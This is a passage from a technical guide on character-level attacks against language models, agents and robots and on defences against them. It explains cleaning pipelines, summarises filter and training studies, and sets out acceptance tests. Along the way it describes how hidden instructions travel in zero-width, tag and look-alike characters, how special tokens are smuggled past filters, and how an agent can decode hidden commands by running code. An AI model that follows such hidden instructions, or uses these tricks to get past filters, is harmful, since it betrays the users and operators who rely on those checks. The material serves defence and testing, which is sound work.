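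The attacker also may not have fully adapted to the weaker defences. The search removes any edit that a successful attack doesn't need, which normally includes any edit that the cleaning step undoes. When the system removed extra spaces, 83.7% of the attacks succeeded, so at most about 16% of the final commands should still have contained spaces to clean up. Yet the paper reports that cleaning changed 41.8% of them. Unusual cases, such as a tab that becomes an ordinary space, could explain some of this. If the attacker didn't fully adapt, these defences are weaker than they appear in the table.

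### A test for a particular robot

A tester can separate these effects by running the same scenes under several instructions. "Put the bowl on the stove" is a suitable task if the scene also contains a plate, because moving either object is harmless and the tester can easily tell which one the robot moved.

| Instruction | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| The clean command, run repeatedly | How often the robot succeeds, and how much it varies by chance |
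| A blank instruction | Whether the image alone is enough for the task |
| A plain request for the plate | Whether the robot can follow a different command in this scene |
| Random edits at 5%, 15% and 30% of letters | The likely effect of accidents, and how it grows |
| The same edits after the system's cleaning step | Whether the cleaning repairs them without changing valid commands |
| Edits chosen by an authorised search in a simulator | How far a capable attacker could control the outcome |

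For every run, the tester should record whether the bowl reached the stove, the plate or neither. If the robot succeeds with a blank instruction, the scene is a poor test of how spelling affects the robot, and the tester should choose one where the outcome depends on the instruction.

A test of random edits needs many different spellings, because two misspellings of "stove" may produce quite different tokens. If an edit redirects the robot, the tester needs to repeat the run with the bowl in slightly different places, and to run the clean command with the bowl in those same places. Otherwise they can't tell a reliable attack from one that works only in a single arrangement.

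Most of this testing can be done in a simulator, but the final commands should also be tried on the physical robot, since the gibberish results differed so much between the two. In the tests with the SO-100 arm, an operator stood by to stop unsafe movements. That precaution is necessary even with harmless commands, because a robot that misreads its instruction may do something that neither the user nor the attacker intended.

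## Filtering and training against character-level attacks

A developer can clean text before the model receives it, train the model to cope with altered text, or both. Cleaning is the better first step because it completely undoes many edits and works with hosted models that the developer can't retrain. A robot with a fixed set of tasks can go further by replacing the whole command with an approved one, but most chat models and agents have to accept text that isn't on a preset list.

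### The cleaning steps in order

1. Normalise the text.
2. Remove or flag invisible characters.
3. Fold homoglyphs, which means replacing look-alikes with the letters they imitate.
4. Normalise again.
5. Escape any text that imitates a special token, so that the tokeniser treats it as ordinary text.
6. Send the same cleaned string to every filter and to the model.

Special tokens must be escaped after every step that changes characters, because those steps can create new ones. Suppose an attacker puts a zero-width space inside the written form of a special token. If software looks for special tokens before removing the space, it finds nothing, and removing the space then restores the token. Full-width brackets work the same way, since NFKC turns them into ordinary ones.

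Removing characters can also leave text that isn't normalised. If a zero-width space separates an "e" from an accent stored as its own code point, normalisation can't merge the two. Removing the space makes them adjacent, so the text then needs normalising again.

| Step | What it catches | What it leaves | Legitimate text it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFKC normalisation | Full-width, circled and mathematical letters, some unusual spaces | Cyrillic look-alikes, small capitals, zero-width characters, variation selectors, tag characters | Powers, fractions and other notation |
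| Removing invisible characters | Zero-width characters, variation selectors, tag characters, direction overrides | All visible edits | Persian and Indic scripts, emoji, some flags |
| Folding homoglyphs | Cyrillic and Greek letters inside Latin words | Whole words written in look-alikes | Words that mix scripts |
| Escaping special tokens | Written forms of the model's markers | Ordinary tokens that resemble special ones | Code and manuals that quote the markers, if the software deletes them |

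None of these steps repairs typos, decodes Base64 or removes a gibberish suffix made of ordinary characters. The Unicode Consortium says that every form of normalisation leaves ASCII text unchanged.

### Normalising once, in one place

NFKC is a reasonable choice for a service that sorts support messages, where a lost superscript rarely matters. A mathematics tutor needs NFC, which preserves the notation but also leaves full-width and mathematical letters unchanged. The developer can add a rule that converts styled letters only when several in a row spell a word, so a single bold "v" for a vector stays bold.

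The Unicode Consortium points out that joining two normalised strings can produce text that isn't normalised. For example, one string may end in "a" and the next may begin with a separate circumflex, and NFC would combine the two into "â". Software that assembles a page from fragments should therefore join them before cleaning the text. It should add the conversation's special tokens only after cleaning, which might otherwise alter or disable them.

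Two programs can also normalise the same text differently. Unicode guarantees the same result across versions only if both versions define every character in the text. A filter using an old version may leave a recently added character unchanged while the model's server converts it. Cleaning the text once and passing on the result avoids this mismatch.

A tokeniser's settings may include normalisation, but the program that serves the model may not apply them. To check, the tester sends "bank" to the running server in plain and full-width letters and compares the resulting tokens. If the tokens are identical, something converted the full-width letters to plain ones. A second pair, "é" as one code point and as two, tests for NFC. Even if the server normalises its input, filters that run earlier still receive the original text, so the developer shouldn't rely on the server for normalisation.

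### Which invisible characters to keep

Deleting every invisible character is safe for most English but damages text in other languages. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without one. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelt without its non-joiner, and "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala looks wrong without its zero-width joiner. Many emoji also need joiners to combine several symbols into one picture, or a variation selector to appear in colour.

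The same document describes where these characters are legitimate. A non-joiner may appear between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian. In Indic scripts, either character may follow the sign that removes a consonant's vowel, with some conditions on the surrounding letters. Neither rule allows a joiner between two Latin letters. The Unicode Consortium wrote the rules for identifiers, such as usernames and web addresses, so a filter for running text also needs an exception for emoji and may need others.

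Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed broader rules for Unicode 18.0 in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*. They call an invisible character "misplaced" if it has no reasonable interpretation where it stands. Examples are a variation selector without a suitable character before it, a tag character outside a valid flag emoji, and almost any invisible character that repeats the one before it. Under these rules, software should display misplaced characters as missing glyphs, usually empty boxes, because attackers can use them for spoofing and prompt injection.

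These rules would expose most of the hidden messages described earlier. In a row of 800 variation selectors, at most the first is in a valid position. Tag characters that spell "Reply VIOLET" don't form a flag. A message in zero-width binary almost always contains two equal digits in a row, which means the same character appears twice in a row.

However, they don't catch enough to protect a model. The proposal doesn't treat a single variation selector after an ordinary letter as misplaced, even when that combination has no defined effect. Text with one selector after every letter would pass, although this edit more than halved Qwen3-30B's accuracy on maths problems. Single zero-width spaces between letters would pass too. A filter in front of a model should be stricter, keeping selectors only in the combinations that Unicode lists and removing zero-width spaces from inside Latin words.

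A filter can remove a character silently or flag it, depending on what the character could do. People often paste a stray zero-width space without knowing it, and rejecting their message would achieve little. A long run of invisible characters in a page that an agent is reading should trigger a warning, and the log should keep the original text so that someone can decode it.

Removing direction overrides doesn't change the stored order of the text. In the earlier payment example, the wrong account number would remain, so the software must show the user the cleaned text before anyone approves the payment.

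### Folding homoglyphs without rewriting other languages

Unicode's table of look-alikes maps about 6,565 characters to the ones they resemble. It is meant for detecting look-alikes, not for normalising text, as paultendo explains in a personal blog post, *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. Programs use the table to reduce two strings to "skeletons", and if the skeletons match, the strings look alike. Documentation for a Perl implementation on MetaCPAN says that a skeleton isn't intended for display, storage or transmission, so it shouldn't be passed to a language model either.

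The look-alike table and NFKC sometimes disagree, which is another reason to run the steps in a fixed order. For example, NFKC turns the old-fashioned long "ſ" into "s", the letter it stands for, but the look-alike table turns it into "f" because the two look similar. Applying NFKC first gives the correct "s".

A safer way to fold homoglyphs is to check one word at a time. If a word is mostly Latin but contains a Cyrillic "а", the filter replaces that letter with its Latin lookalike. It leaves Russian words alone, because converting them would garble the text. For example, "сор", Russian for "litter", would become "cop". Some legitimate words do mix scripts. Russian writers sometimes add a Cyrillic ending to a Latin brand name, and scientific terms can combine Greek and Latin letters.

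An attacker can exploit the exception by writing a whole word in look-alikes, so that "сор" stands for "cop" in an English sentence. The filter can detect this by comparing skeletons and flagging a lone Cyrillic word that looks like an English one. It can't safely convert the word without knowing which language the writer meant.

Accents on Latin letters pose a similar problem. An attacker can add a combining accent to every letter, but deleting these accents would misspell words in some languages. Yoruba, for instance, puts an accent above some letters that already have a dot below, and Unicode has no single code point for some of these combinations, so they must be written with a combining accent. Limiting the number or share of accents does less damage than banning them.

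### Keeping special tokens out of user text

The most reliable way to escape a special token is to tokenise untrusted text separately, with recognition of special tokens switched off. Any marker written in the text then becomes several ordinary tokens, and the software adds the real markers around them. This leaves the text unchanged, so a programmer can still ask what a marker means. Deleting the marker would make that question impossible to answer, and if an attacker had nested one marker inside another, deleting the inner one could join the outer pieces into a new marker.

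If the serving program offers no such setting, the developer can insert an ordinary space into the marker, then check the tokens to confirm that the reserved token is gone. Neither method blocks the ordinary tokens that can partly replace special ones.

### Giving every component the same text

Cleaning fails if the filter and the model receive different versions of the text. A filter that checks the original may miss a forbidden word broken up by zero-width spaces, which cleaning then removes, so the model receives the word whole. If the filter checks a cleaned copy but the model receives the original, a hidden message can get through. Approval windows and logs should also show the cleaned version, with a note of what the software removed.

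In an agent, web pages, files, emails, tool descriptions, skills and the results of earlier tool calls need the same treatment as the user's prompt. So do the links and messages the agent writes, before they leave the system.

Agents that run code can bypass this defence. If a program decodes the hidden characters in the original file, it outputs plain text, which no cleaning step will change. The agent may then follow the decoded instruction. Cleaning makes the model less likely to notice the hidden text, but limits on what the agent may do with tool output are still necessary.

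Coding agents must also not save the cleaned text over the original. A file in Hindi may need the joiners that cleaning removes, and an editing tool that looks for an exact passage may fail if the agent supplies a cleaned version of it. The agent can read the cleaned copy while the software keeps the original and records where the two differ.

### What filtering achieved on Laya

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) tested filters and training on Laya, an open model that chooses between named options. Laya takes a text, a question and the options, and returns a probability for each option but generates no text. Software might use it to decide which department should handle a complaint. It has 421 million parameters and a limit of 512 tokens.

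The study applied 81 kinds of attack to 566 test items with 3 to 12 options each. Language models wrote the items and their correct answers. Most of the results below come from a version of Laya that the researchers trained further on 2,818 synthetic examples. It answered 87.1% of the unedited items correctly, and the next table shows what share of those items it got wrong after each edit.

| Edit | Right answers lost (%) |
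|---|---|
| A zero-width space after every character | 72 |
| Full-width letters | 71 |
| A Cyrillic look-alike for every letter that has one | 57 |
| Variation selectors after 30% of characters | 54 |
| Soft hyphens after 30% of characters | 41.0 |
| Zero-width spaces after 30% of characters | 36.5 |
| Cyrillic look-alikes for 30% of letters | 19.7 |
| Combining accents | 12.4 |
| Greek look-alikes for 30% of letters | 11.8 |
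| Cyrillic look-alikes for 10% of letters | 5.7 |
| A right-to-left override | 2.6 |

Random guessing would lose about 77% of the right answers, given the number of options in each item, so the model did little better than guessing when a zero-width space followed every character. Full-width letters and accents are visible, although Khan and P write that a reader can't see any of these edits.

Across 16 edits, the damage closely followed the growth in the number of tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). This doesn't prove that broken words caused the damage, because the edits that produce the most tokens also add the most characters or replace the most letters, and a text with several times as many tokens may exceed Laya's limit. An unusually high number of tokens per character is still a useful warning sign, but the threshold has to vary by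 language because many tokenisers need more tokens for text in languages other than English.

Khan and P then compared two filters. The narrow filter removed zero-width spaces, folded Cyrillic letters inside Latin words and deleted sentences that matched a list of suspicious phrases. They based it only on attacks they had set aside for building defences, and finalised its code before producing any results on the other attacks. The broad filter used NFKC, removed all control and format characters, variation selectors and accents after Latin letters, and folded both Cyrillic and Greek. They wrote it with the full list of attacks in mind.

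The table shows the attacks' success rates in percent. For most injected text, success means that the model chose the attacker's option. For character edits and irrelevant text, it means that the model's answer changed from right to wrong.

| Attack | No filter | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected commands and labels used to build the narrow filter | 22.9 | 6.5 | 10.9 |
| Character noise and irrelevant text used to build it | 17.5 | 12.0 | 15.7 |
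| New injected sentences | 36.8 | 27.0 | 15.5 |
| New Unicode edits | 34.9 | 23.7 | 1.5 |
| New long passages of added text | 21.6 | 21.4 | 26.6 |

The narrow filter seems to have cut the damage from new Unicode edits by a third, but the edits' individual results suggest otherwise. Three of the twelve edits in that group appear to use characters that the filter already handled, only at new rates: zero-width spaces after every character, and Cyrillic look-alikes for 10% or all of the possible letters. If the filter had undone these three completely and done nothing about the other nine, the average would have fallen by

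(72 + 57 + 5.7) / 12 = 11.2 points

which is exactly the difference between 34.9% and 23.7%. On this reading, the filter gave no protection at all against new kinds of character, and those nine edits still destroyed about 32% of right answers. A test that changes only the rate of a known edit will therefore make a filter look more general than it is.

The broad filter's 1.5% is a best case, showing how well cleaning can work when its designers have thought of the right characters. It doesn't measure how well cleaning works against characters they overlooked. Developers are therefore better off removing whole categories of characters, with exceptions for legitimate uses, than listing known bad ones.

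Neither filter changed the fine-tuned model's accuracy on unedited items, but the filters may still have damaged the text. A model can often tell that a review is positive even if a filter has misspelt some of its words, so a translation or copying task would reveal more of any damage. Under attack, long passages of added text did more harm with the broad filter, which deletes suspicious sentences, than without it.

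### Training on attacked examples

The same study tested whether training could replace filtering. Khan and P trained Laya on the original examples plus 761 extra ones containing injected commands, leaked labels, character noise or irrelevant text. A control model received the same extra examples without the attacks. Training cut the success rate of new injected sentences from 33.4% to 3.4%. Losses from new Unicode edits fell by only 3.0 points, from 34.7% in the control.

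The study's summary reports a larger improvement for "character edits", from 25% to 20%, but that figure also includes irrelevant text. Training on character noise alone reduced the damage from new Unicode edits by 3.7 points but made the model 6.2 points more vulnerable to new irrelevant text.

One explanation is that the injected sentences all name an option, a pattern the model can learn to ignore. A soft hyphen and a Greek letter share no such pattern, and they produce different tokens. There was also little training on character noise. When four kinds of attack took turns, only about 190 of the extra examples contained it, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from much more training. The similar training that improved the robot models so much included every kind of noise in their test.

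Training and filtering worked better together than either did alone. Across all the tests of character edits and irrelevant text, average losses were 23.0% without a defence, 17.1% with the broad filter, 16.0% with training, and 9.1% with both.

Another defence is to withhold suspicious answers. Character edits tended to lower Laya's confidence, and a confidence check could partly separate successful edits and irrelevant text from unedited items, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The check worked less well for injected sentences, because Laya was often very confident in the attacker's choice. A threshold set to give 5% false alarms on familiar tasks gave 15% on an unfamiliar task and other languages.

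### When the attacker can choose

All these figures are averages over fixed attacks. Khan and P also simulated an attacker who tries 34 strings on each item and keeps whichever works. The strings were injected sentences, edited option descriptions and decoy options, not character edits.

| Defence | Average string (%) | Best of 5 (%) | Best of 34 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 53.9 | 87.0 |
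| Narrow filter | 18.1 | 48.6 | 84.2 |
| Broad filter | 13.3 | 31.0 | 54.0 |
| Training on attacked examples | 5.3 | 15.0 | 57.9 |
| Training and broad filter | 2.8 | 9.5 | 34.6 |

The narrow filter reduced the average string's success by about a fifth, but it barely affected an attacker who could choose among 34 strings. Training performed very well on average, yet more than half of the items still had at least one string that worked. Five tries succeeded less often than the earlier formula for independent tries predicts (about 63% for the narrow filter), because some items resisted most of the strings.

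This attacker is unusually well informed, since the simulation always picks the best string, but it can't invent new strings or adapt them to the filter. The results therefore don't put an upper limit on what a determined attacker could do, or show how much repeated tries would help with character edits.

Unlike a chat model, Laya is small, can't write text and has no trained refusals, so nobody can infer a jailbreak rate from these numbers. All the models in the study share one underlying network, the data are synthetic, and the paper is a preprint. The large difference between known and unknown characters is more likely to hold elsewhere than any particular percentage.

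### Training with varied tokens

Another approach changes how the tokeniser splits text during training, without changing the characters. The model sees "revolution" as one token in one example and as "re", "vol" and "ution" in another, so it learns that different splits can spell the same word.

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* tested this on a Llama model with about one billion parameters, using a word game with questions such as which of four words ends with "o". The researchers trained separate copies of the model on different kinds of splits, then tested each copy on standard and random splits. In the "two-way" method, software repeatedly cuts a token into two smaller tokens. In the "uniform" method, it chooses with equal probability among all possible ways to make a given number of cuts.

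| Splits during training | Accuracy with standard splits (%) | Accuracy with random splits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 94.0 | 64.2 |
| Two-way, one cut per ten tokens | 94.8 | 83.1 |
| Uniform, one cut per ten tokens | 93.8 | 89.0 |
| Two-way, one cut per two tokens | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| Uniform, one cut per two tokens | 96.2 | 95.6 |

An attacker who searched for harmful splits reduced the ordinary model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1%. With the uniform method, accuracy under attack was 69.6%. This large improvement requires no extra computation when the model runs, but the attacker could still make the model fail on roughly a quarter of the questions.

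The gain seems to come from the variety of splits rather than from choosing them with equal probability. The two-way method can never split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", because the vocabulary lacks the intermediate pieces "revol" and "volution". Allowing three-way cuts as well made the model more resistant to stronger searches. Making the probabilities equal without adding new splits brought no significant improvement.

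They also put ten solved examples with varied splits in the prompt of a larger Llama model, without training it. On the word game, accuracy with random splits rose from 70.3% to as much as 81.8%. Improvements on general knowledge and reasoning tests were mostly small. Like the attack, this method requires control over the token sequence.

The main experiments split unchanged text, so they show little about homoglyphs or invisible characters. A smaller test, using a model with 50 million parameters, did include altered text. After the model was trained from scratch with varied splits, its accuracy on questions with keyboard typos rose from 29.3% to 41.5%, which fits an increase from 12 to 17 correct answers out of 41. Its accuracy on abbreviations fell from 37.8% to 27.0%, and its overall score fell slightly. The test had too few typo questions to establish whether the method helps with typos.

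Training on varied splits is most useful to a developer who releases a model's parameters, because anyone who runs the model can then choose its input tokens. It is unlikely to replace removing invisible characters, since inserted variation selectors reduced maths accuracy far more than splitting alone did. The study didn't test refusals, so it is unknown whether this training would stop the attacks on safety training that Geh and colleagues found.

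### An acceptance test

A defence is ready for use only if it works on attacks its designers didn't plan for and doesn't damage ordinary text. The tester should freeze the model, the cleaning code and the pass rules before starting. The pass rules below are examples, and a payment agent needs stricter ones than a film recommender.

| What to test | Method | Example of a pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Individual code points | Put every Unicode code point inside an English word and clean it | No invisible character survives outside the listed exceptions |
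| Unseen kinds of edit | Ask someone who hasn't seen the cleaning code to choose the edits | Each kind lowers accuracy by at most 3 points |
| An adaptive attacker | Provide the cleaning code and 50 tries per prompt | Edited prompts succeed no more often than 50 plain tries |
| Clean accuracy | Ask the same questions with and without the defence | The interval excludes a loss of more than 1 point |
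| Languages and notation | Compare the text before and after cleaning | Readers of each language find no new errors |
| Routes into the system | Put test text in prompts, pages, files, tool descriptions and tool output | Every filter and the model receive the same string |

The first check can be exhaustive because a cleaning program always gives the same output for the same input. It needs only a short script and no language model. The script should also test each character twice in a row and next to letters from other writing systems, since the cleaning rules depend on the surrounding characters.

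Unseen edits should use new characters or methods, not just the old ones at new rates. The tester should report results for each kind of edit separately, because an average can hide complete failure on some of them. Each test also needs the clean baseline and the harmless edited questions described earlier.

The adaptive attacker should combine edits and adjust them after each failure, for example by switching to typos when the filter removes zero-width spaces. Khan and P recall that Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences against adversarial inputs, all of which had passed their own designers' adaptive tests. The attacker should therefore preferably come from outside the team that built the defence.

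Measuring clean accuracy takes more questions than testers might expect. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, the defence makes the model lose 2 correct answers and gain 2 others. The paired formula gives a margin of 2.0 points on either side of zero, so the test can't rule out a loss of 1 point. With 1,000 questions, and 10 answers lost and 10 gained, the margin is 0.9 points.

The language samples should contain the characters most at risk: Persian and Malayalam words with non-joiners, Sinhala words with joiners, Yoruba accents, Russian sentences with English names, family emoji, the flag of England and mathematical powers. A model may answer correctly from damaged text that a user would find insulting or unreadable, so a score alone isn't enough.

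The developer needs to repeat the test after any change to the model, the tokeniser, the serving program or the version of Unicode. Freytag and colleagues expect the criteria for misplaced characters to change between versions. A new exception for a legitimate emoji or script can also give attackers a new place to hide text.
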